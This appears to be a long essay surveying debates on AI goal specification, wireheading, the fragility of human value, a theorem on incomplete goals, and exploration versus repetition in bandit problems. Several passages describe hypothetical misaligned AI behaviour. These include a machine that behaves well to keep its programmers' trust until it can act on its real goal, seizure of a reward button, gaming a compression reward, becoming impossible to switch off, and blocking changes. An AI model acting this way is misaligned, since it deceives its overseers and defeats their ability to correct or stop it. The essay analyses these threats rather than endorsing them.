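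Yudkowsky said that the story "might or might not be fact", and it is probably a legend. One commenter had heard it in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences, but could trace it only to second-hand accounts. A book from 2000 attributed it to a television programme. The difference was film exposure in some versions, and night and day or grass and forest in others. About 50 years afterwards, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalled suggesting that a network might have picked up a difference in lighting, whereas the story describes a failed test at the Pentagon.

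The mathematical point holds whether or not the tank story is true. The reserved photographs had the same weather pattern as the training photographs, so a perfect score on them could not show whether the network was detecting tanks or clouds. But Yudkowsky also needed readers to believe that trained systems do make such mistakes, and a story that cannot be traced to a source is poor evidence for that. His 2006 reply to Hibbard relied heavily on the story. The mistake in the story also caused only embarrassment, because the Pentagon tested the network before relying on it.

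### Whether a superintelligence would make the mistake

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed with Yudkowsky that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but doubted that a superintelligence would confuse them with happy people. He argued that a superintelligent machine might fill the world with smiley faces if that was its goal, but it "wouldn't do this by accident", because intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. Legg also thought such a machine would understand human morality. He had never seen hemlock but knew it was poisonous because he had heard how Socrates died, and people talk about right and wrong far more often than about hemlock.

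Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would predict people very well. But he argued that a machine that studies people to predict them will group together everything that makes them say yes, including honest persuasion, bribes, drugs and arguments with hidden flaws. People call only some of these legitimate, and the machine doesn't need that distinction unless it helps with prediction. He compared this to manipulating Bob, a man who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. The manipulator needs to know about Bob's belief but can ignore what is in the safe.

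Legg answered that soap operas, politics and a friend's account of a break-up are all full of moral judgements, so nobody can predict people well without learning how they make such judgements. He added, and they agreed, that learning people's morality wouldn't give the machine any reason to adopt it. Legg's objection is strong against the idea that the machine would mistake a molecular picture for a person. It leaves open what happens if the builders fix the goal before the machine has learned enough about people to know what the builders meant.

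Human behavior is some evidence on this point. One commenter observed that we like seeing babies smile, so we carry photographs of them, and that we like the sweetness of fruit, so we drink diet cola. We know that the photograph isn't a baby and the drink isn't fruit juice, but we enjoy them anyway. The commenter didn't see why an AI couldn't end up keeping rows of smiley faces in the same way.

Several readers thought the molecular pictures were a bad example. One would have preferred an AI that put a drug in the water supply and left everyone deeply content. Another feared a universe full of smiling people, even truly happy ones, and wasn't worried about smiley faces, because the hard part was deciding what to maximise. Yudkowsky had included such a case. He wrote that even if a superintelligence's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, it would take a human face, wire it into a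 permanent smile and copy it.

He supposed that the machine would seem to work until then, because while it was weak it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. A commenter thought its motive would be worse. If ten programmers each smile 200 times a day for ten years, the machine collects about 7.3 million smiles. A thousand devices that each print one face a second would pass that total in about two hours. A machine that could predict this early on would gain very little from the programmers' smiles and a great deal from keeping their trust until it could build the devices. The programmers could then learn nothing about its goal from its good behaviour.

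### Reward and compression

With a reward button, the machine doesn't need to recognise happiness. People watch what it does and press the button when they approve, and its only goal is to receive as many presses as it can. This resembles an upbringing, which one reader of *Fake Utility Functions* expected AIs to need because "we acquire morality much as we acquire knowledge". The predicted failure is that the machine takes over the button. Supervisors might press it 50 times a day, but a machine pressing it ten times a second would get 864,000 rewards a day, and more if it stopped anyone from interfering.

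Yudkowsky wanted to use AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal reward-maximiser, in his case against Hibbard. The definition was exact enough that nobody could reply that a better implementation would avoid the problem, but he left it out because it would have taken too long to explain. Researchers call an agent's seizure of its own reward signal "wireheading". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* adds that an agent like AIXI may never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

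Hibbard offered an answer in another 2012 paper. His agent builds a model of the world and scores the state of that model, ignoring the signal from a button or sensor. It would have no motive to deceive itself by tampering with a sensor, because it would predict that tampering would leave the world no better and so would give the plan a low score. The builders still have to specify which parts of the model are people and what would be good for them, which is the difficulty the button was supposed to avoid.

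Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, proposed rewarding a machine for compression progress. The machine stores its observations and is rewarded whenever it finds a shorter way to encode them. For example, if it works out the law of gravity and its record of falling objects shrinks from a million bits to 300,000, its reward is 700,000. It gets no reward for a blank wall, which it can already describe briefly, or for random noise, which has no shorter description. Schmidhuber called this "a simple principle" and used it to explain curiosity, beauty, art, science, music and jokes.

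At a conference in 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber recommended progress in compressing data as a goal for AI. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the machine would pursue this goal without producing any science or music. It could build a box that encrypts a long, repetitive string of digits with a secret key and sends out the result, which looks random without the key. When the box reveals the key, the machine can compress a million bits to a few hundred, which counts as nearly a million bits of progress. The box can then choose a new key and repeat the process many times a second.

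In Schmidhuber's technical papers, the reward for curiosity can be added to other rewards, such as those for food. This reasonably defends the principle as an explanation of why people and animals explore, but not as the only goal of a superintelligence. The appeal to art and science repeats the mistake of the person who expected complexity to produce maternal love.

### Cooperation, universal drives and obedience

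Other proposals rely on goals that any intelligent being is supposed to have reason to share. Mark Waser's *Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than "Friendly AI"* (2011) bases one such goal on game theory and the evolution of ethics. Cooperation evolves among selfish creatures when they meet repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. The usual objection is that cooperation stops benefiting one side once it becomes far stronger than the other. If a machine cooperated only for its own advantage, and people did work worth 1 unit a year to it but used land and energy worth 100, it would do better without them. A machine that valued cooperation for its own sake would still need to know whom to cooperate with and what counts as a benefit to them.

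How much this objection matters depends on how power is distributed. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky reported that he and Hanson both expected AI to gain enormous powers, but Hanson thought a whole economy would hold them, while Yudkowsky expected a single mind to. Many machines of similar strength would have good reason to keep agreements with one another, but not necessarily with us, and Yudkowsky saw "no comfort there for those attached to Life As We Know It".

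A reader of *Fake Utility Functions* hoped to find a universal ethics in "universal instrumental values", which are things that are useful whatever else one wants. The reader disliked fixed utility functions because an agent that maximizes one will never knowingly change it. A paperclip maximizer, for instance, would refuse to start preferring staples because it expects that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. The reader wanted a machine that could learn from the world what was important, but presented the idea only as a starting point that probably wouldn't work.

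Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes tendencies that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would have unless its designers counteracted them, such as improving itself and modelling its own operation. He presents them as a reason why even an AI with harmless goals could do harm. This is a serious problem for an ethics based on universal drives. If every AI has these drives, so does a paperclip maximizer, and having them doesn't distinguish a good machine from a bad one. A machine that pursued them for their own sake would keep gathering means without ever using them for an end.

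Obedience looks like a more modest goal. A commenter named Roland suggested first building a "neutral obedient AI" that only answered questions, and then asking it how to build a friendly one. Stuart Armstrong replied that a clever enough machine could rule the world by answering questions. It might design a planned economy that needed its constant advice, and within a few years nobody could safely switch it off. The reader who had suggested universal instrumental values pointed out that Roland's AI had no desire to rule the world. That is a fair reply if the builders have succeeded in giving it no goal beyond answering. Armstrong also thought "obedient" was nearly as hard to define as "friendly", since the machine would have to know whose orders to follow and what to do when they conflict.

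Yudkowsky wanted his readers to stop proposing solutions until they had studied the problem, and he told anyone who proposed one anyway to look for its flaws themselves instead of waiting for him to do it. Some of them later made this a game. *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong post, invites readers to propose a utility function so that others can explain how it would go horribly wrong. It begins with a suggestion made at a London meeting that an AI might be safe if it cared only about one small area. Someone at the meeting answered that the AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

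## What it means to say that value is fragile

The goals that people propose in the Friendly AI Game leave out most of what human beings want. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky instead considers what a mind would do with the universe if it had every part of human value except one.

The essay, which Read the Sequences reproduces, makes two claims. The broader one is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. A paperclip maximizer's goals don't meet this condition at all. The narrower claim, about fragility, is that more than one human value, but not every one, would be fatal to lose. It concerns minds whose goals nearly meet the condition.

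The fragility claim would be true even if only two values were fatal to lose. This makes it easy to defend but also limits what follows from it. Suppose human value has 100 parts, three of them are fatal to lose, and a designer forgets five parts at random. The chance of forgetting at least one of those three is about 14%. It falls to zero if the designer knows which three they are and checks for them. The danger depends on how many values are fatal to lose and whether anybody has noticed them.

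### Three minds with something missing

Yudkowsky gives three cases. In one, the mind lacks boredom, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. How bad this is depends on how much a repeat is worth. If the first playing is worth 1 and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, the whole endless series is worth only 2. If every repeat counts in full, the mind has lost nothing. (Whether an efficient mind would seek novelty anyway is a separate question.)

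Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings should be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In effect, it has become its own experience machine. Yudkowsky thinks the future would be good if this mind pursued both the feelings and the things they are supposed to be about.

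The remaining mind values everything people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't quite sure whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat. If it is, he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

These cases are not equally persuasive. A hedonist would think the universe of unfounded good feelings excellent, and might see nothing wrong with the endless replay. The universe without consciousness should trouble a hedonist most. Moore, however, thought a beautiful world had value even if nobody would ever see it, so he could have seen some value in that universe.

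Yudkowsky also needs more than the intuition that something is missing. Many people would refuse to enter an experience machine, which is some evidence that real achievement adds value to a life. But the same people might still prefer a universe full of blissful illusions to an empty one. To agree with Yudkowsky, they would have to think the two are worth nearly the same.

### Missing from the world or missing from the goal

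A world can lack something good by accident. Imagine a planet whose people have never thought of music but have friends, jokes, science and good food. They are missing something, but hardly anyone would call their world worthless, and a visitor could introduce them to music.

If a powerful optimizer that gave music no weight controlled a planet, it would redirect every hour and every kilogram of copper that goes into music to other uses, because doing so would raise its score. Yudkowsky emphasises that this loss would be permanent. Good things appear because somebody who values them acts to create them, and once whatever controls the future has lost a value, nothing is left that would want to restore it.

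An optimizer that gives no weight to a good might still produce some of it as a by-product. If it values friendship, and friends like to sing together, there will be singing until the optimizer finds a way to produce friendship with fewer resources. The good disappears only if it uses resources that would serve the optimizer's goal better elsewhere and the optimizer is capable enough to notice.

The case for fragility therefore has to show both that an optimizer will drive a good it ignores down to about the lowest possible level and that a world with so little of that good would be nearly worthless. The planet without music suggests that the second claim can be false even when a good is completely absent.

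### Adding and multiplying

Whether the second step holds depends on how different goods combine. Suppose an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods. If it values them all equally, it gives each one 10 units. If it ignores one, the other nine get about 11.1 units each and the tenth gets nothing. The table shows the overall value under three rules for combining the amounts. In the last column, the optimizer has not forgotten the tenth good but gives it only a tenth of its proper weight. (In the product, a good's weight is its exponent.)

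| How the goods combine | All ten goods | One good ignored | One good at a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of the square roots | 31.6 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Product of the amounts | 10 billion | 0 | 2.6 billion |

If value is the sum of square roots, an optimizer that ignores one of the ten goods loses only 5% of the possible value. A superintelligence that pursued only one good would still score 10 out of 31.6, nearly a third of the maximum. If value is the product, ignoring even one good reduces the total to zero.

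The last column matters because builders may be more likely to give a value the wrong weight than to omit it. Giving a value a tenth of its proper weight is a large error, but it preserves about a quarter of the product. Yudkowsky's three minds all lack something entirely, so they are not evidence about errors in weight.

A mixture of the sum and the product matches Yudkowsky's claim that some losses are fatal and others aren't, though neither does alone. In one such mixture, value is the sum of the square roots of nine goods, multiplied by 1 if anyone is conscious and by 0 if nobody is. Ignoring one of the nine goods lowers the value from 30 to 28.3, while ignoring consciousness lowers it to zero. On this picture, the three cases are arguments that novelty, contact with reality and consciousness each multiply the value of other things. The argument is strongest for consciousness, since it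 is hard to say what a friendship would be worth if neither friend felt anything.

The percentages also depend on the scale. The tenth root of the product ranks all divisions of the 100 units in the same order as the product, but the optimizer that gives one good too little weight now scores 8.7 out of 10, or 87% of the maximum instead of 26%. A future that scores zero on one scale also scores zero on the other, so only someone who calls a future "nearly worthless", rather than entirely worthless, has to specify the scale.

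MIRI and LessWrong's older wiki page both illustrate fragility with a ten-digit telephone number. Whether a call reaches the right person behaves like a product of ten factors, each of which is 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ninety other numbers differ from the right one in exactly one digit, and none of them reaches the right person. The comparison explains what fragility would mean, but it gives no reason to think that human values combine in this way.

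The comparison with a telephone number also implies more than Yudkowsky claimed. Every digit of the number is essential, but he said that only some values are. A digit is either right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't cover a good that gets too little weight. And a caller who reaches a stranger can hang up and try again, whereas Yudkowsky thought people would not get a second try.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

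Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which an incomplete goal leads to disaster. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person has to act through a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes.

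They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of those attributes further, use the freed resources to increase something its goal does include, and get a higher score. The two researchers remark that the result isn't surprising and that the final state may not even be bad.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for ruin. Write *s* for a state of the world, U(*s*) for its value to the person, and C(*s*) ≤ 0 for the requirement that resources can pay for it. For every level of value *u*, the set

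{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}

must be compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either unaffordable or undesirable. If this holds, then the robot eventually pushes the person's value down to any level one cares to name, however low, provided that at least one of the attributes its goal leaves out has a low enough floor. If it doesn't hold, then for some incomplete goals the robot can raise its own score as far as possible while the person's value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

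This can happen even when values simply add up. Suppose there are two goods, whose amounts can total at most 20, and an amount *s* of either is worth 1 − 2^(−*s*). Ten units of each are worth almost 2 in total. A robot that maximizes only one good pushes the other to its lowest possible amount. If that minimum is 0, the robot gets 20 units of the good it maximizes and the world is worth about 1, half of what was possible. If the minimum is −10, the robot gets 30 units and the world is worth about −1,022. A negative amount of comfort, for example, might be pain. The sum of square roots in the table looked safe partly because no good in it could fall below zero.

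A NeurIPS referee for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised its theorem, roughly, as the claim that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The summary is fair about the floors, which the researchers assume rather than derive. But the theorem also shows that the robot will end up in such a part of the space whichever attributes its goal includes, as long as the goal leaves out one with a low enough floor.

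In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two problems. One is that a person can avoid a loss if the things a robot neglects have a high enough minimum. In his example, the value of the world is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be no more than 20. A robot that maximizes only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. That total of 4.25 is a loss for somebody who began with 3 of each, but a small gain for somebody who began with 2 of each.

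The other problem is that compactness excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem is therefore about a worse kind of ruin than "Value is Fragile" is, because the futures Yudkowsky describes there are dull and pointless, with a value of about zero rather than one that falls without limit.

Neth suggests two replacement conditions. "Minimal Balance" requires that in the best possible state, at least one attribute missing from the robot's goal is above its minimum. If this holds, the robot ends up in a state worse than the best possible one. "Actual Balance" requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, the robot eventually makes things worse than if it had done nothing.

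Both conditions are plausible, but they don't determine how much value is lost. The sum of square roots satisfies Minimal Balance, even though ignoring one good reduces value by only 5%. It fails Actual Balance if today's world scores low enough. For example, if the world now scores 20, an optimizer that ignores one good in ten will raise the score to 30. With the product, Actual Balance holds as long as today's world has some of every good.

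All of these results concern a robot that pursues a fixed goal indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains by the robot's measure can be real gains if it somehow keeps the attributes left out of its goal constant. The person can also benefit by replacing the goal at regular intervals, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. He prefers to let the robot run until things get worse and then switch it off, which works only if the robot allows it.

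### Whether human beings are fragile to one another

Yudkowsky's three cases are examples, and a general argument would have to explain why small differences in values should usually be disastrous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for such an argument in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. The best he found relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

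Two goals may rank all the outcomes that people ordinarily choose among in nearly the same way. A very powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of outcomes, and in most of that space the two goals may be unrelated. The best outcome by one goal would then be no better by the other, on average, than a random one. A random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing to us, so the result would be about as bad as turning everything into paperclips.

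Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. It doesn't always do so. With the sum of square roots, an optimizer that ignores one of the ten goods still gets 95% of the value, however hard it searches for the best division among the other nine. Carlsmith also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's three minds differ from us in quite specific ways. A mind that differs slightly in some other way might cause no trouble.

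He then points out that the general argument isn't restricted to machines. Some of his own friends would be happy with a future that repeats the best experience forever, or one in which everybody lives in an experience machine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, and these friends would in effect be paperclip maximizers to him.

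Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral views to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral views likewise agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity, but disagree in extreme cases. A classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, would be content with an empty one. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of the best pleasure might each consider the other's universe a waste.

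Partiality adds to the problem, since Bob may want a good life mainly for himself and Sally mainly for herself. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves a year from now, because falling in love or watching a documentary might have changed their values by then.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and thinks a great many people would do much better than paperclips. But anyone who uses the argument against AI needs a reason why it doesn't work equally well against other people. One possible reason is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. He regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people's selfish wants are limited, so someone with a whole galaxy would have plenty left over for others. If so, developers might be able to give an AI limited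 wants too.

He concludes that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent has total control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop any of them from becoming a dictator. But a balance of power among machines would not be enough if none of them cared about human beings.

People on Yudkowsky's side sometimes answer that it is absurd to argue over who should control an AI that is about to kill everyone. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it doesn't establish how large a difference in values has to be before it matters.

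A reader objected more directly that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, population growth would be bad for each of us, because it reduces our share of power. The reader doubted that anyone would do better, even in selfish terms, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the idea that any difference in values is a threat, and the reader extended it to a world with many AIs, unless they were warlike or united against us. It doesn't apply to the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which a single optimizer controls everything.

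### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how much of the best achievable value humanity would achieve if it survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach.

They measure value with gambles, which puts phrases like "nearly worthless" on a scale. If we should prefer a 50–50 gamble between a near-ideal future and early extinction to the certainty of some other future, then that other future is worth less than half as much as the near-ideal one.

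Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. There is no war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, compares the certainty of this world with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that their strong intuition in favour of the certain utopia is mistaken.

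One of their reasons is that a single flaw might cost most of the value without anybody noticing. A society might treat conscious digital beings as property. It might instead give them votes and find that they soon outnumber everyone else and run the world, which would be a disaster if human values are special. If the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, a small population of very happy people would miss almost all of that value. On other views about population, a vast number of barely happy lives would be the failure. If variety matters, a future of nearly identical lives might be worth little, even if each was designed to be as good as possible. This is Yudkowsky's boredom case applied to a whole society.

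Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the value of the future is the product of many factors like these. A future that scores 90% on each of seven factors would be worth only 48% as much as the best one, which falls short of "mostly great". But if no factor can be negative, the model can't give any future a negative value, and a future that spread suffering across many planets might well be worse than no future.

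Their other reason concerns resources. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use a large share of the reachable galaxies, and use them in close to the best way. Such a future can still be hard to achieve if value has an upper limit. According to the summary, on a natural version of the view that good things and bad things each have a limit and are totaled separately, a future can fall short of "mostly great" if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things.

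On some views, many futures come close to the best. On one such view, we subtract the bad from the good and then apply a low upper limit to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

Much of their list shows that people with different moral views would find one another's ideal futures disappointing, as Carlsmith had argued. For example, a universe full of blissful machines with no friendships might be ideal to someone who thinks only experience matters, but a catastrophe to someone who also values friendship and knowledge. This disagreement makes it hard to choose a target that everyone would accept. It is weaker evidence that a small error would ruin the future by any particular person's values.

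Missing most of the possible value is also different from having almost none. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best must be barren or hollow. A common-sense utopia, meaning our own world with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Yet many people would mourn its loss, unlike that of the futures Yudkowsky describes. A person could therefore accept that the best futures are an extremely narrow target and still reject Yudkowsky's claim that missing it leaves almost nothing of value.

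A commenter on the summary doubted that any of this matters yet, and thought people should first learn to control AI and make sure somebody well-intentioned is in charge, since such a person would leave plenty of time to work out the answers. The summary's author replied that the questions do matter, but that the work is exploratory and it isn't clear how much anyone can do about them.

A narrow target can still be likely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought says the essay's arguments led MacAskill to reconsider views such as his earlier estimate that the future, if humanity survives, had an expected value of less than 1% of what it might be. But aircraft designers could build another machine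 after a crash, while people might not get a second attempt if an optimizer already controlled the future.

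## Whether a mind without human boredom would repeat itself

In "Value is Fragile", as reproduced on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who argues that boredom evolved because it is useful, so minds without it will fail and disappear. An animal that kept digging where it had found nothing would starve, and a scientist who ran the same experiment forever would stop learning from it. If the critic is right, any intelligent AI would acquire boredom, and its builders wouldn't have to specify it. Yudkowsky had given his main reply earlier that month, January 2009, in "In Praise of Boredom".

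### What people get bored with

Yudkowsky put boredom in his top three human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He thought that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, and that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

Human boredom is selective. People don't mind breathing the same way for decades, and nobody wants to grow tired of learning from evidence. But they do tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers, and changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time wouldn't help. Yudkowsky suggested looking for novelty between the low-level processes that support everything else and high-level ones such as reasoning or caring about conscious beings. He imagined a conscious chess computer that finds every game fresh until it can watch its own program and sees the same routines run at every move.

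Some commenters preferred the simpler rule that people don't get bored with things they do as a means to something else. This would explain why people don't get bored with breathing or with making Mario jump, but not why a job can be very boring even though it pays for everything else a person wants.

Robin Hanson doubted that people value novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. He thought many seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion mainly as a sign of status. One commenter replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another said that some players enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times. When a reader answered that they might be noticing finer details each time, someone objected that "novelty" was coming to include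 watching the same film over and over. The objection is fair, because if any repetition people enjoy counts as novel, no observation could show that they don't want novelty. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people dislike repetition enough for a single experience replayed for ever to seem intolerable, and Hanson's examples aren't evidence against that.

### Exploring only as far as it pays

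Yudkowsky argued that boredom is one way of exploring, but not the most efficient. A paperclip maximizer would first put a lot of resources into finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the expected savings from further research shrank, it would do less research and more manufacturing, always using the best method it had found. He wondered whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for a similar reason, since a discovery is worth less to someone with little time left to use it. But a commenter in their seventh decade reported tolerating boredom less and having to work harder to find anything new.

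Computer scientists study this trade-off by imagining a gambler who faces several slot machines with different average payoffs and doesn't know which is best. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying another to learn more about it is exploration. A gambler who explores too little may stay with a worse machine forever, and one who explores too much wastes plays on machines that are almost certainly worse.

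Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule called UCB1. The gambler tries every machine once and then gives each a score:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln *t* / *s*)

Here *t* is the total number of pulls and *s* is the number of pulls on that machine. The gambler always pulls the machine with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 1,000 pulls, a machine tried 10 times gets a bonus of about 1.18, while one tried 990 times gets about 0.12.

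If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the averages never change, the expected number of pulls on a worse machine in *n* pulls is at most

8 ln *n* / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

where Δ is the gap between its average payoff and the best machine's. Once the worse machine has had 8 ln *n* / Δ² pulls, its bonus is at most half the gap, so the gambler chooses it only if one of the observed averages is misleading. The proof shows that such flukes add fewer than five pulls on average, however long the game lasts.

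Suppose two machines have averages that differ by 0.1. The table compares UCB1 with a gambler who has a fixed taste for variety and picks a machine at random in 2% of pulls and otherwise picks the one with the better average.

| Total pulls | Worse machine under UCB1, at most | Share of all pulls | Worse machine with 2% random pulls, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11,057 | 1.1% | 10,000 |
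| 1 billion | 16,583 | 0.002% | 10 million |
| 1 trillion | 22,109 | 0.000002% | 10 billion |

After a million pulls, the two gamblers play similarly, but only one still tries the worse machine at the same rate as before. Auer and colleagues point out that a constant rate of random exploration makes the total loss grow in proportion to the number of pulls. They propose lowering the rate as the gambler's estimates improve. The human wish for a steady supply of novelty resembles the fixed 2% rate of exploration, which an efficient gambler would abandon.

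The figures for UCB1 are upper limits, and a 2025 textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, replaces the 8 in the formula with a 6, which lowers them to about 8,300 pulls in a million and 12,400 in a billion. But Lai and Robbins had shown earlier that a strategy that does well whatever the payoffs are must keep trying the worse machine. For machines that pay out 55% and 45% of the time, this means roughly 690 pulls in a million and 1,030 in a billion.

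### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler thought that Yudkowsky's example, the paperclip maximizer, was unrepresentative because it settles into a routine when it has run out of useful things to discover. He argued that while most possibilities remain unexplored, an efficient optimizer avoids returning to the same ones, which is the main behaviour by which we recognise boredom. A gold-mining machine wouldn't tire of digging holes, but it would give up unproductive scientific research. He concluded that boredom is a universal instrumental value, which a wide range of machines would acquire without anyone programming it in.

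In a recorded interview that Tyler discussed in July 2011, Yudkowsky replied that an ideal decision-maker has a standard solution to the trade-off, but one that leads to a future we would find boring and worthless. Tyler said Yudkowsky asserted this with little argument. He also doubted that such a mind would soon finish exploring, because spreading through the galaxy requires experiments on an enormous scale.

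The slot-machine example supports Tyler about the early stages. With a gap of 0.1, the UCB1 limit is larger than the total number of pulls until the gambler has made about 7,100, so it doesn't restrict exploration before then. More machines extend this period. With 10,000 worse machines, all 0.1 below the best, the limits add up to about 166 million pulls in a billion, or 17%, but only 221 million in a trillion, or 0.02%. Yudkowsky was describing what a mind does until the end of time, so a long initial period of exploration doesn't refute him unless something keeps renewing the need to explore.

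### A changing world and an unlimited choice

A changing world would renew the need to explore. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies gamblers who can't assume anything about the statistical process that generates the payoffs. For a simpler case, suppose that after every million pulls somebody replaces both machines with new ones, whose average payoffs again differ by 0.1, and tells the gambler. The gambler has to start learning again each time and may try the worse machine 11,000 times in every million pulls. Over a billion pulls that is 11 million times, compared with 16,600 if the machines never change. If nobody announces the changes, the gambler also has to keep checking for them.

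Exploration is then permanent, though it takes up only about 1% of the pulls. An optimizer that controlled everything around it might also stop the changes. If new machines reduced its payoffs, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from installing them.

Even with an unlimited supply of options, a mind can do best by repeating one of them most of the time. Suppose it learns exactly what an option is worth by trying it once, and that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a million turns, it does best to keep looking until it finds an option worth about 0.999, which takes about a thousand tries on average, and then to repeat that option for the remaining 999,000 turns. With only ten turns left, it should settle for any option worth more than about 0.76.

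One reader asked whether there is a best moment to repeat, and how an AI could be sure it had found it. The AI doesn't need to be sure, because it can do what the mind in the example does and stop looking when the likely improvement is worth less than the turn it would use on another try.

The result is very different if value has no ceiling. Suppose one option in a hundred is worth more than 10, one in ten thousand more than 100, one in a million more than 1,000, and so on. The mind would spend an average of about 400,000 of its million turns looking, because even a very rare discovery could justify a long search. Paperclips probably have a ceiling, since each needs some minimum amount of material, but nobody knows whether experiences have one.

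A civilisation could explore forever without giving anyone in it a varied life. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have found, over and over, while AIs without consciousness search for a better level. If the AIs find one, the aliens all switch to it and play that one repeatedly instead.

### Whether competition would favour explorers

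Yudkowsky claimed that the vast majority of possible expected-utility maximizers would explore only so much and then repeat the best option they had found. One reader of "Value is Fragile" objected to counting possible minds this way, arguing that if one kind of mind drives a competing kind extinct, the winner should count for far more, however many designs of the losing kind are possible. The reader added that something that explores forever may be easier to evolve than something that explores for a while and then stops.

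The point about counting is good. The other is weaker, because UCB1 has no separate instruction to stop exploring. Its exploration bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the same short rule produces both early exploration and later repetition.

Another commenter argued that we should look at minds that have evolved. Parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer from boredom, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem not to. The commenter thought the animals that get bored tend to live longer, have larger brains and meet a wider range of conditions, all of which make learning more useful. On this view, boredom should survive because only minds that keep learning will stay powerful as long as intelligent competitors keep changing one another's surroundings. The evidence is thin. The commenter judged whether animals mind boredom mostly by how little they move, and these animals share ancestors,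 so they are not independent cases. A third reader pointed out that fruit flies and coastguards both search in Lévy flights, patterns of many short moves and occasional long ones, and considered this mathematically optimal, but a coastguard search ends once the missing boat is found.

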